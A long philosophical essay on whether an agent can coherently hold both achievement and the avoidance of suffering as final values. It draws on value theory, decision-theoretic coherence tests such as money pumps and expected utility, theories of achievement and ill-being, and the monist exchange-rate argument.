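# Can an agent coherently hold several final values? Achievement, suffering and the structure of an objective

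## What final values are and what a coherent objective requires

A final value is something an agent values for its own sake, and not only for what it leads to. Many people have at least two. They want to achieve things, meaning to succeed at something difficult through their own competent effort, even if nobody pays or praises them for it. They also want suffering to be avoided, where suffering means pain, distress and any other experience that is bad for the one who has it. These values often don't conflict, but sometimes an achievement involves a good deal of suffering, and the person has to choose. Philosophers of value ask whether an agent can hold both coherently, and decision theorists, who study what makes a set of preferences reasonable, have exact versions of the same question. Evolutionary biology is relevant because natural selection produced both the capacity for pain and the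 urge to strive, and some people take that history as a reason to distrust one or the other.

### Final and instrumental value

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it leads to. Money is the standard example. Heathwood (2015) points out in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that money would not be worth having if its owner could not use it to get anything else.

One way to find a person's final values is to keep asking what is good about the things they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone who thinks it is good to help people in need. They say helping is good because it meets those people's needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. Asked what is good about pleasure, they eventually answer that it just is good, and the chain has reached a value that does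 not derive from another. A few philosophers deny that the chain has an end. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic, meaning that it derives from something else. But people do stop somewhere, and that is enough for them to have final values, whether or not the things they stop at are really valuable.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a different check, which is that instrumental values change with beliefs about causes and effects while final values (he calls them "terminal") stay the same. For example, a man whose sister has a dangerous pneumonia wants to give her penicillin. If he became convinced that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her, because he would still want her to live.

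The check is complicated by cases where something else matters more. The brother would not save his sister if doing so would also cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, but that hardly shows that her life mattered to him only as a means. Similarly, a person who turns down a great achievement because it would hurt too much has not shown that achievement was never a final value for them.

### Why "final" is not quite "intrinsic"

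Many writers use "intrinsic value" to mean final value. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two distinctions that this usage runs together. The distinction between final and instrumental value is about whether a thing is good as an end or as a means. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value is about whether a thing has its value in itself or from its relations to other things.

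Once the contrasts are separated, a thing might be good for its own sake because of its relations. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An identical dress from the same shop would not be a substitute. One might object that the dress is only a means to feeling connected with Diana. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress, but that the valuing itself is still not instrumental, since admirers do not simply find the dress useful.

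Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, thinks the older notion withstands these objections. An end is something a person can bring about, and nobody can bring about a dress or a pen, only a state of affairs involving one. If a friendship is good only on condition that it makes the friends happy, Tucker would say that the good thing is the happy friendship, which already includes the condition, and that counting the friendship as well would count the same good twice.

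This matters a little for achievement. A climber and a helicopter passenger can stand on the same summit, but only the climber has achieved anything, because of how each got there. Korsgaard's distinction allows the climber's success to be a final value that depends on its history. Tucker would count the history as part of the thing valued. Either way, the climber can care about the success for its own sake, so "final" is the safer word.

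### One basic value or several

Value monism holds that there is exactly one basic final value, while value pluralism holds that there are several, none reducible to another. The classic monists are hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is basically good and only pain basically bad. W. D. Ross was a pluralist whose basic goods included virtue, knowledge and deserved pleasure.

It can be hard to tell how many final values someone holds, and Heathwood suggests counting what makes things good. On this count, a hedonist who values both the pleasure of drinking coffee and the pleasure of finishing a proof is still a monist, because both are good for the same reason, that they are pleasant. The source of each pleasure doesn't help explain why it is good. Someone who values pleasure and knowledge can't become a monist by naming a single good, "being either pleasure or knowledge", because on that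 theory a piece of knowledge is good simply for being knowledge.

A theory that includes both achievement and suffering is hard to classify because one is a good and the other a bad. Heathwood counts goods and bads separately, so a theory with one basic good and one basic bad is monist. This suits hedonism, since pleasure and pain at least look like two ends of one scale, but it suits achievement and suffering badly, because nothing about achievement explains why agony is bad. Counting this way is open to doubt even for hedonism. Shelly Kagan, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), holds that hedonists need an account of what makes a life go badly as well as one of what makes it go well. If we count values by the explanations they need, someone who holds achievement and the avoidance of suffering as basic values is a pluralist.

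Pluralism of this sort concerns what is basically valuable, not what people should have in mind when they decide. A monist can agree that everyday choices involve friendship, knowledge and beauty, and hold that all of these count through their contribution to one thing. A monist can even advise people not to think about that one thing. Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of right action from a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism* credit this distinction to a 1971 paper by Bales. Suppose that only suffering mattered in the end, and that people who throw themselves into difficult projects suffer less than people who monitor their own distress. The best advice would then be to pursue achievement as if it mattered for itself. So the fact that sensible people weigh both achievement and suffering does not show that both are basic, and using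 a single rule of thumb does not make someone a monist.

### Four ways to spend a year

Suppose an agent must choose among four possible years, and its final values concern how much achievement and how much suffering each contains.

| Option | Achievement (more is better) | Suffering (less is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Expedition | 10 | 6 |
| Expedition-plus | 10.5 | 6 |
| Quiet | 4 | 1 |
| Quiet-plus | 4.5 | 1 |

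Expedition is a long, cold and dangerous journey that succeeds. Quiet is a year at home with modest work and few troubles. Each "plus" version adds one small success and no suffering.

I stipulated these scores; nobody has measured them, and philosophers dispute whether there are any such quantities to measure. Franz Brentano, whom Heathwood quotes, thought it foolish to suppose that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied by 127 or by 1077, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony, and achievement looks no easier to put on a scale. Someone who doubts that the quantities exist can still accept that Expedition has more of both achievement and suffering than Quiet, and that each plus is a slight improvement. That ordering is enough for some arguments, but any argument that adds or multiplies the scores requires real quantities.

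The scores also leave open how much the agent wants each year overall. That takes preferences.

### Preferences, utility and expected utility

An objective is whatever ranks outcomes for an agent and so guides its choices. Decision theorists build it from preferences. Most philosophers think that preferring one option to another means judging it more desirable or more worthy of choice, while many economists treat a preference as just a disposition to choose.

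The difference affects whether an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferring is just choosing, everyone's preferences are complete, since a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. If preferring is judging, a person may have no judgement about how two options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as doubtful that an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

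Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Transitivity is harder to give up, though some have tried. A buyer who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and C and A by beauty might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with.

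When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so they are not enough to guide risky choices. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

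Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to use preferences about lotteries to assign utilities that do more than rank options. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. We can offer them a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until they are indifferent between the gamble and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would do equally well, and no option has an absolute utility.

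An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky calculates it for the sick sister. Suppose her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, and her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without. The expected utility of giving her penicillin is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the expected utility of withholding it is 0.3.

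Why should anyone rank gambles by this average? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from four axioms about preferences over lotteries:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
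- **Independence:** an agent that likes B at least as much as A still does so when the same chance of some third thing, C, dilutes both.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent ranks every lottery by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity and Independence both have critics. Many people say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10, which would violate Continuity. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. Maurice Allais challenged Independence with a pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the shared 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options,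 many of the same people switch, preferring a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, yet many people who make them see no reason to change either one.

### Three tests of coherence

People who call an objective incoherent may have different faults in mind. The weakest requirement is that an agent can hold its values together without contradiction. Beliefs contradict each other when they cannot all be true, but desires are not true or false. Patricia Marino argues in *On essentially conflicting desires* that what counts is whether the agent could fulfil them all. By that standard, achievement and the avoidance of suffering are compatible, since a year with scores of (10, 0), with a great deal of achievement and no suffering, involves no contradiction. The conflict in Expedition comes from the cold and the terrain. Bernard Williams similarly stressed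 that conflicts between moral obligations are contingent, as Beirlaen (2011) reports in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*. Perhaps some achievements involve suffering by their nature, but Marino argues that essential conflicts of this kind are common and no worse for an agent than accidental ones.

An agent can meet that demand and still not know what to do, so a stronger demand is that its values rank all the options. Suppose the agent is sure only that one year is better than another if it is better in achievement or suffering and no worse in the other respect. This principle settles two of the six possible pairs among the four years, putting Expedition-plus above Expedition and Quiet-plus above Quiet. In each of the other four pairs, one year has more achievement and the other has less suffering, so the agent needs something further, such as a rate of exchange between achievement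 and suffering. It might also conclude that some of the years are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think a rational agent need not fill such gaps, because rationality governs the judgements people make and does not oblige them to have one about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in setting a weaker condition than completeness, that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement. The agent with four open pairs meets this condition as far as transitivity goes, because it could rank both Expedition years above both Quiet years, or the reverse, without creating a circle.

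An agent fails the remaining test if acting on its preferences can lead it to an outcome that is worse by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this failure with an academic who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it is more prestigious, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. The academic's preferences are complete, because they cover every pair of contracts, but they are cyclic.

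A more careful academic would foresee this and stop at the assistant professorship, knowing that one more swap would lead to another and end in the original job minus the fees. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. Now the dean begins by asking for a fee to keep the full professorship and close the matter. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards. At the last offer they would take the assistant post over the full one, so the middle offer is a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate one. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up an associate professor. They prefer the full professorship minus a small fee, so they pay to keep what they already had. Gustafsson insists that the victim know the whole arrangement in advance, because losing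 to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality.

An agent choosing among the four years can end up worse off without paying any money. If it starts with Expedition-plus and trades its way to Expedition, it gives up half a point of achievement without reducing its suffering, which is a loss by its own standards. Gustafsson holds that there are compelling money-pump arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and something close to one for Continuity. If he is right about Completeness, the four open pairs are a defect in the agent's objective. Anyone who thinks they are harmless has to explain how an agent with no preference between Expedition and Quiet-plus avoids this loss.

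## Whether achievement and suffering are separate values

The agent with four open pairs has a problem only if achievement and suffering are separate values. If achievement mattered only for how it makes people feel, anyone who thinks pleasure and pain share a scale could convert the achievement scores into pleasure, weigh them against the suffering, and put the Expedition years and the Quiet years in a single order. Philosophers have tried to reduce achievement to pleasure, to satisfied desire and to relief from suffering, and a few have instead explained suffering as a kind of failure. Judging these attempts requires a closer account of what achievement is.

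### What makes something an achievement

In *Failure*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that all achievements are difficult for the person who does them, and that this person brings about the result competently. She rejects the view that achievements are valuable because they produce something good. Curing cancer would fit that view, but running a marathon and reaching the South Pole produce nothing beyond themselves.

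Bradford defines difficulty in terms of effort, so it varies from person to person. Tying one's shoes is an achievement for a small child or for someone with the use of only one hand. Peeling a banana is usually a success but not an achievement. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, points out the awkward consequence that a virtuoso violinist who finds a complex piece easy achieves nothing by playing it, though almost everyone else would find it extremely hard. However, if the undertaking includes the years of practice, the virtuoso worked very hard for that performance.

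The competence condition excludes flukes. Bradford imagines Charlie, who has never played golf and takes a wild swing while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. Many achievements involve luck, but the achiever must have some understanding of what they are doing, and Charlie has none.

Neither condition requires the result to be worth having, so pointless feats can qualify. Thomas Hurka measures achievements partly by the complexity of the plans behind them. In a review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, Richard Kraut objects that by this measure it would be a great achievement to carefully demolish every building in the world and save the materials, even if this served no purpose. Kraut thinks carrying out an elaborate plan is worthwhile only if it draws on mental or physical capacities worth having. Bradford would presumably call the demolition an achievement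 too, but she counts the value of the result separately, so she can add that it would be a terrible thing to do.

Near misses are harder for Bradford to explain. In 2017 Gary Robbins ran the Barkley Marathons, a race of at least 100 miles through Tennessee with a 60-hour limit. He went off course in the last two miles and finished six seconds late. Bradford does not require an achievement to reach a goal, because some achievements are discoveries that nobody was aiming at. Roy Plunkett, for example, discovered Teflon while trying to improve refrigerators. But without that requirement, the six seconds make almost no difference to Robbins's achievement, since his effort and competence were nearly the same either way. Mathison thinks they make a great difference, which he explains by the badness of failing rather than by a smaller achievement.

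The same question arises for Expedition, which scores 10 for a journey that succeeds. If the party had turned back within sight of its destination, the journey would still score nearly 10 on Bradford's account. It would score much lower on the ordinary sense of "achievement", which includes success.

### Whether success adds anything

Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that a person develops and exercises the capacities central to human nature. An achievement combines effort, which exercises the will, with competence, which exercises reason. One attraction of this explanation is that it makes difficulty itself valuable, whereas most theories treat it as a drawback.

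In *Perfection and Success*, Hasko von Kriegstein objects that a theory of this kind cannot tell success from competent failure. He imagines two equally outstanding women who apply to the University of Southern California in successive years, with equally strong applications. The university accepts one and rejects the other, only because in the second year it has set aside an unusual number of places for rowers. The woman who got in has achieved something, while the other has failed. Yet they exercised the same capacities to the same degree, so if that exercise is all that matters, neither is better off.

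A perfectionist can accept this and say that whatever is valuable in an achievement is also present in a competent failure. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists ought to give this reply, but he counts it as a drawback that most people think success is better than failure even when only luck separates them. Some perfectionists say instead that our capacities have built-in goals. If practical reason is a capacity for attaining ends, perhaps nobody exercises it fully without attaining them. Von Kriegstein replies that a capacity can be directed at success even if succeeding doesn't mean using it better. The two applicants pursued the same goal equally well. He adds that perfectionists must show that capacities have these goals without assuming that achievement is good, because otherwise they won't have explained why it is good.

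Bradford's more recent view avoids part of the objection. She now treats attaining an end as a good in addition to exercising the capacity, so the successful applicant is better off even though she exercised the capacity no more than the unsuccessful one. Most people will like that verdict. But it relies on success having value of its own, and the view gives people who doubted that no new reason to believe it.

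### Achievement as a source of pleasure

For a hedonist about welfare, an achievement is good for someone because of the enjoyment of doing it, the relief when it is over and any later pleasure. Expedition's 10 points have no value in themselves. Bradford says it is far from clear that all worthwhile achievements bring more pleasure than pain. A hedonist could answer that any that don't are not worthwhile, at least for the achiever.

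The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, which gives its users whatever experiences they like. Guy Fletcher turned it into a comparison between two whole lives, which Joe Nelson discusses in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism* (2020). Trudy does groundbreaking research on stem cells, runs marathons, writes acclaimed novels and has a family. Flora has spent her life since birth on a machine that gives her the same kinds of experience. Fletcher stipulates that the two women feel equally good at every moment, so a hedonist must say that their lives go equally well, which Fletcher finds very hard to believe.

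Besides lacking achievement, Flora has no friends and doesn't know what her situation is, and either of these might explain why Trudy seems better off. Nelson also discusses Brad Hooker's more controlled comparison of two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more significant achievement. Hooker still thinks the life with more significant achievement is better.

The futurist Greg Stock once told Yudkowsky that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that pleasure is involved in most of what people do, but denies that this makes it their only reason for doing it. For example, a man who takes ibuprofen while writing is glad to lose his headache, but he may care more about finishing the piece.

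Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill shows only what he values. A hedonist about welfare can grant that he values discovery for its own sake and still think his life would go better with the pill, since people can want things that do them no good. The case of Trudy and Flora is a bigger problem for the hedonist because it concerns whose life goes better.

Nelson replies that people would favour Trudy even if hedonism were true. He hypothesises that we notice that certain things reliably bring people more pleasure than pain, and come to think of those things as good in themselves. We don't do this with things that are means by definition, such as money and medicine, or with activities that people usually do for some further end, such as bathing. Achievement, friendship and knowledge are not obviously means to anything, so we mistake them for final goods. John Stuart Mill had given a similar account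 of desires. Nelson thinks that if Mill's account were applied to judgements of value, it would wrongly predict that nearly everyone regards money as good in itself.

Nelson grants that his hypothesis is speculative, but he needs only to show that we have no better reason to believe that our intuitions track what is good for us. If he does, the intuition about Trudy is not good evidence against hedonism, and he would prefer hedonism to its rivals because it is simpler.

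This is a serious difficulty for anyone whose case rests entirely on the machine. However, hedonists also rely on a judgement about value, that pleasure is good, and they need a reason to trust it that defenders of achievement don't have for their own judgement. Nelson's argument is also only about welfare. If it is right, Yudkowsky is mistaken about what benefits him, but he would still want to make real discoveries.

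### Achievement as a satisfied desire

Desire theorists hold that what is good for people is getting what they want. On this view, an achievement is a satisfied desire that was hard to satisfy. Bradford doubts that this explains why achievements are valuable, because satisfying an easy desire might benefit someone just as much. She is also inclined to think that an achievement can be good for someone who never wanted it, though she admits this is controversial. Intuitively, satisfying some desires also does people no good at all. *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker, 2015) mentions someone who wants, for its own sake, to count all the blades of grass in the lawns along a street.

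If desire theorists can answer these objections, they have one explanation for both values. Achievement is good for people because they want it, and suffering is bad for them because they want to be without it. If we count values by how many explanations they require, as Heathwood recommends, this view is close to monism.

But the agent still wants two things. An explorer who wants to reach the pole and wants not to freeze has two desires, and neither exists for the sake of the other. Learning that both are desires won't help the explorer choose between them.

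### Achievement as relief from suffering

Teo Ajantaival holds that preventing suffering is the only thing valuable in itself, a position he calls minimalist. On his view, achievement, friendship and even pleasure are valuable only insofar as they help prevent suffering. They may help a great deal, since absorbing work can keep a person from despair and a capable person can do more for others. He says that he experiences the usual long list of goods, including achievement, and that constantly assessing them by their effects on suffering would be counterproductive. When goods conflict, he compares their effects on suffering, because he sees no principled way to rank them without a common measure.

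He asks why we should prevent preventable suffering, if not for its own sake, and whether the person suffering would accept any other answer. He also worries that if other things have independent value, enough of them could outweigh suffering that they do nothing to relieve. We might then fill Mars with good things while people on Earth went without help.

Many achievers would say that this account does not describe their motives. A mathematician may still want to prove a theorem after learning that the proof will spare nobody any distress, including the mathematician. Ajantaival can reply that his claim is about the value of the work, and that the mathematician need not be thinking about suffering.

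Two of the four years show what this reply implies. Expedition-plus contains one more success than Expedition and exactly as much suffering. Suppose that the extra success doesn't relieve anyone else's suffering either. On the minimalist view, neither year is then better than the other, while an agent who values achievement for its own sake prefers Expedition-plus. Ajantaival has to say that this preference is groundless, but his question about preventable suffering does not show that it is. The question supports treating the avoidance of suffering as a final value, which a pluralist already does.

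### Why a theory of goods leaves the bads open

One way to look for a connection between achievement and suffering is to ask what the opposite of achievement is. Shelly Kagan (2014), in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, warns that such questions are harder than they look. Philosophers had mostly discussed what makes a life go well and assumed that an account of what makes it go badly would follow. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, considers whether ignorance is the corresponding bad if knowledge is good. Everyone is ignorant of infinitely many truths, so every life might then be infinitely bad. The corresponding bad could instead be false belief, unjustified belief, or belief that is both, and the claim that knowledge is good does not settle which.

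A bad is also different from the absence of a good. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Christopher Woodard describes a man, Ash, who loves chocolate but one day gets no pleasure from it because something is wrong with his sense of taste. He is worse off than he would have been with the pleasure, but its absence is not itself a bad. For Woodard, a bad is something that makes a life worse than it would have been with a neutral feature in its place. Suffering clearly fits this definition. Mathison imagines that an excruciating back pain stops him on his way to buy an ice cream. The pain is bad for him in addition to depriving him of the ice cream.

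Lack of achievement does not pass this test. Mathison argues that, outside morality, failure requires an attempt at some goal. He has not failed to climb Everest, for example, because he has never tried. Similarly, Quiet scores 4 for achievement and Expedition scores 10, but the lower score doesn't mean that anything went wrong in the quiet year.

It is less clear whether failure of that sort is bad in itself. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that a failed project can have bad effects or prevent something good, but that the failure itself does not lower a person's welfare. Kagan similarly doubts that frustrated desires are bad in themselves, since someone who doesn't get what they want has only missed an improvement. Heathwood replies that on a day without sun, a person who wants sun seems worse off than one who doesn't care. The indifferent person is in a neutral state,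 so something in the other person's state must be bad. Heathwood tentatively concludes that what is bad is getting something one is averse to.

Bradford takes a similar approach to failure. People often aim at one outcome rather than another, as when a runner aims to match last year's time rather than run slower. If she runs slower, she gets the outcome she was aiming against, which Bradford counts as bad in itself. If a tornado stops the race moments after the start, she has neither succeeded nor failed. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, focuses more on how the failure happens. On this view, an archer who shoots well but loses the arrow to a gust of wind has missed out on a good, while it is positively bad for someone to miss because they went ahead without knowing how to shoot.

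None of these views makes suffering the opposite of achievement. If Rice is right, achievement may have no negative counterpart. If Bradford is right, a failed expedition is bad in a way that the suffering score doesn't measure, because people can fail without suffering.

### Suffering as a kind of failure

Suffering might still be a kind of failure. Bradford proposes this for pain. She says that nearly everyone has a standing aim to feel good rather than bad, and that pain is bad because it defeats that aim.

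Kauppinen thinks it is backwards to explain the badness of pain by an aim to avoid it. Pain is already bad, which gives people good reason to adopt the aim. Infants plausibly have no such aim, yet their pain is bad for them. An adult who has been misled into admiring pain may also lack the aim, and pain is still bad for that person. It would not be merciful to remove the ability to form aims from someone in agony while leaving the agony as it was. Kauppinen reports that Bradford would answer the case of the person who cannot form aims by holding that different theories of welfare are true of different kinds of creature. Raibley (2022), in *Less than Zero?*, also finds it unacceptable to explain the badness of experiences by a standing aim to avoid them.

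Kauppinen himself proposes that the feeling of suffering itself presents us with the aim of ending it, and that we are failing at this aim as long as the suffering continues. This can be true of an infant's pain even if the infant has no plans. Kauppinen can then explain achievement and suffering together, because both concern aims implicit in our basic capacities. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, also look for a single basis, and argue that a goal-fulfilment theory can account for bads such as pain if it draws on psychology.

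Kauppinen's reduction is the most promising, because it doesn't require anyone to deny that achievement matters or that pain is bad for infants. But it does require unpleasant feelings to have an aim in something like the way reasoning does. A critic can reply that we want pain to stop because it is bad, in which case the aim doesn't explain the badness. Even if Kauppinen is right, it doesn't follow that relief from suffering is an achievement, since an anaesthetic can remove pain completely with no effort from the patient.

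### Whether achievement counts without enjoyment

Yudkowsky would refuse the pill, but his intuition is that full value requires both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. Hurka's *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019) examines theories with this structure. In radical versions, achievement and pleasure are valuable only together. In moderate versions, each has some value alone, and the combination has more than the sum of the two. Derek Parfit's proposal leaves both possibilities open, while Susan Wolf's theory of meaning in life is moderate.

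Hurka first asks what kind of pleasure such a theory needs. Someone who reads poetry without enjoying it while happily eating chocolate has both pleasure and poetry, but this doesn't add the extra value because the pleasure isn't in the poetry. The pleasure must also be fitting, meaning that its object deserves it, so delight in counting blades of grass wouldn't add the extra value either. Hurka concludes that the pleasure matters mainly as a fitting response to something good, and he regards such responses as a form of virtue.

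As Hurka describes them, the achievement and the attitude towards it each seem valuable on their own. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money, enjoying the sunshine and the earnings but not the golf itself. Hurka still thinks this life is considerably better than one in which Woods earns the same money counting blades of grass on the fairway. Similarly, if Aristotle took pleasure in what he wrongly believed was knowledge of the laws of motion, his attitude was still good. If the achievement and the attitude each have significant value separately, together they may be worth no more than their sum. Hurka doesn't claim to have ruled out an extra value for the combination, but he thinks the usual examples give little reason to believe in one.

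A radical hybrid theorist would say that Expedition's 10 points add no value for an explorer who takes no satisfaction in the journey. The value of achievement would then depend on enjoyment but not on the absence of suffering, since an explorer can be freezing and exhausted but still delighted with the day's progress. The hybrid structure also fits suffering poorly. Mathison argues that it gives an implausible account of what makes lives go badly. A headache, for example, can spoil a morning without being about anything bad.

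### What it would take for the two to be irreducible

To have achievement and the avoidance of suffering as separate final values, an agent need only want more achievement even when nobody's pleasure or suffering changes, and less suffering even when nobody's achievements change. A person with both values might choose Expedition-plus over Expedition for the added achievement, and also accept a painkiller that left the journey just as hard and successful.

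More has to be true for achievement and suffering to contribute separately to how well a life goes, whatever anyone wants. Trudy's life must really go better than Flora's, partly because of what Trudy achieved, so Nelson's explanation of why we think so cannot be complete. Suffering must be bad for people because of what it is like, not because it defeats an aim. There must also be no deeper fact, about desires, capacities or anything else, that explains why both matter. Nobody can rule out every such explanation in advance, but it would have to apply both to an infant with colic, who has never attempted anything, and to a climber on a summit.

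## The argument that several values need one common measure

An agent with two irreducible final values will sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of the other. An agent that swaps Quiet for Expedition gains six points of achievement and five points of suffering, and one cannot tell from the scores alone whether this is a good trade. Some monists think pluralists have no satisfactory way to decide.

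### The exchange-rate dilemma

A short version of the argument appears in a comment on *What do we care about at the end of time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the post, the last two people alive have one dose of morphine between them. Alice is in severe pain, but the drug would relieve it less than usual. Bob is comfortable, but the drug would give him such bliss that total happiness would be several times higher if he took it. The author thinks comradeship matters here as well as welfare, and offers the case as evidence that people have several final values.

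The commenter replied that anyone with several values needs a rate at which to exchange them. If something the values have in common determines the rate, "that is the true intrinsic value, not either of the ones being exchanged". If nothing does, the person has no principled way to choose. In full, the argument runs:

1. An agent with two final values must sometimes trade one against the other.
2. Either there is a principled rate of exchange between them or there is not.
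3. If there is, something the two values have in common determines it, and this common thing is the agent's only real final value.
4. If there is not, any choice between the two is arbitrary, and the agent has no good reason to recognise more than one.
5. So an agent that chooses in a principled way has only one final value.

This argument goes back at least to the nineteenth century. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that there can be only one ultimate standard for judging ends. Two standards might conflict over the same action, and we would then need a more general principle to decide between them. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, challenged people who reject universal happiness as the common end to say how they would weigh their other ends against each other and against happiness.

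Mill and Sidgwick used the argument in support of happiness, and Ajantaival uses it in support of preventing suffering. He says that someone who wants both to minimise suffering and to have some positive thing for its own sake is not a unified agent, because resources are limited and there will never be enough for either goal. When a critic suggested putting both goals on a numerical scale, Ajantaival asked who could do that without making the numbers up. A pair of scales can compare two objects because both have mass, but he sees no dimension that suffering and positive experiences share.

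Even if the argument works, it does not favour suffering over any other single value, since an agent that cared only about achievement would avoid the dilemma just as well. Another critic told Ajantaival that caring only about the taste of bananas would be equally simple. He replied that suffering is not an arbitrary choice, because everyone finds extreme suffering motivating in their own case. Pluralists can accept this and still hold other final values, so the case for suffering alone still depends on the dilemma to rule those values out.

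### Ranking without a rate

The argument correctly assumes that any agent with limited time and energy will face some trade-offs, but an agent can rank options without a rate of exchange. Suppose it always prefers the year with less suffering and looks at achievement only to break ties. It then ranks Quiet-plus first, followed by Quiet, Expedition-plus and Expedition. That rule may be too extreme, but it is definite and doesn't use any third value.

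A monist can repair the argument by letting "rate" cover any rule for ranking conflicting options. It is then trivially true that either a principled rule exists or none does. The monist must still show that a principled rule depends on a deeper value, and that an agent without a principled rule may as well have only one value.

### Why a rate need not be a further value

If two oranges trade for one apple at a market, the exchange rate compares the two fruits, but it is not a third good that buyers want. A monist might answer that buyers accept the rate only because both fruits give them something else, such as pleasure or nourishment. This is probably true of most people who buy fruit. But someone who wants achievement and the avoidance of suffering for their own sakes may simply care about one more than the other, and how much they care about each is not a further thing they want.

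Suppose one agent will accept a point of suffering for each point of achievement. It chooses Expedition over Quiet, because six extra points of achievement outweigh five of suffering. Another agent demands two points of achievement for each point of suffering. It would need ten extra points, so it chooses Quiet. We could subtract suffering from achievement at either agent's rate to get a net score. But Expedition-plus is better than Expedition because it contains another success. The higher net score follows from that success and doesn't explain why it is worth having. By Heathwood's method, which counts values by what makes things good, both agents still have two values.

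Bernard Williams rejected the assumption that people can weigh two considerations against each other only by means of a third. In a passage that Elinor Mason quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls this assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". People weigh beauty against cost, for example, without treating either as a form of the other or both as forms of something else.

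Chris Kelly's work suggests that the measure might instead be strength of desire. As Heathwood reports the argument, an ideal agent would want each good thing to the degree that it is good. Kelly thinks any two desires are comparable in strength, and concludes that any two goods are comparable in value. Desires may not always be comparable in this way, but when they are, their strength measures the things people want without being one of those things.

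### One scale of value and several things on it

A monist may still ask what the scale measures, and one answer is goodness. Justin Klocksiem defends a theory in which only one kind of value is morally crucial, but several distinct properties have it. Heathwood explains how this makes comparison possible. If someone's enjoyment and understanding yesterday were both good, there is presumably a fact about how good each was, and we can compare those amounts of goodness. We can do so even if it makes no sense to ask whether the person got more enjoyment or more understanding, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the Earth's speed is greater than its size.

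This does not make goodness the single final value. Heathwood points out that the valuable thing is worth wanting, not its property of being valuable. An explorer who wants to reach the pole may also believe that reaching it would be good, but that belief does not make reaching the pole a means to goodness.

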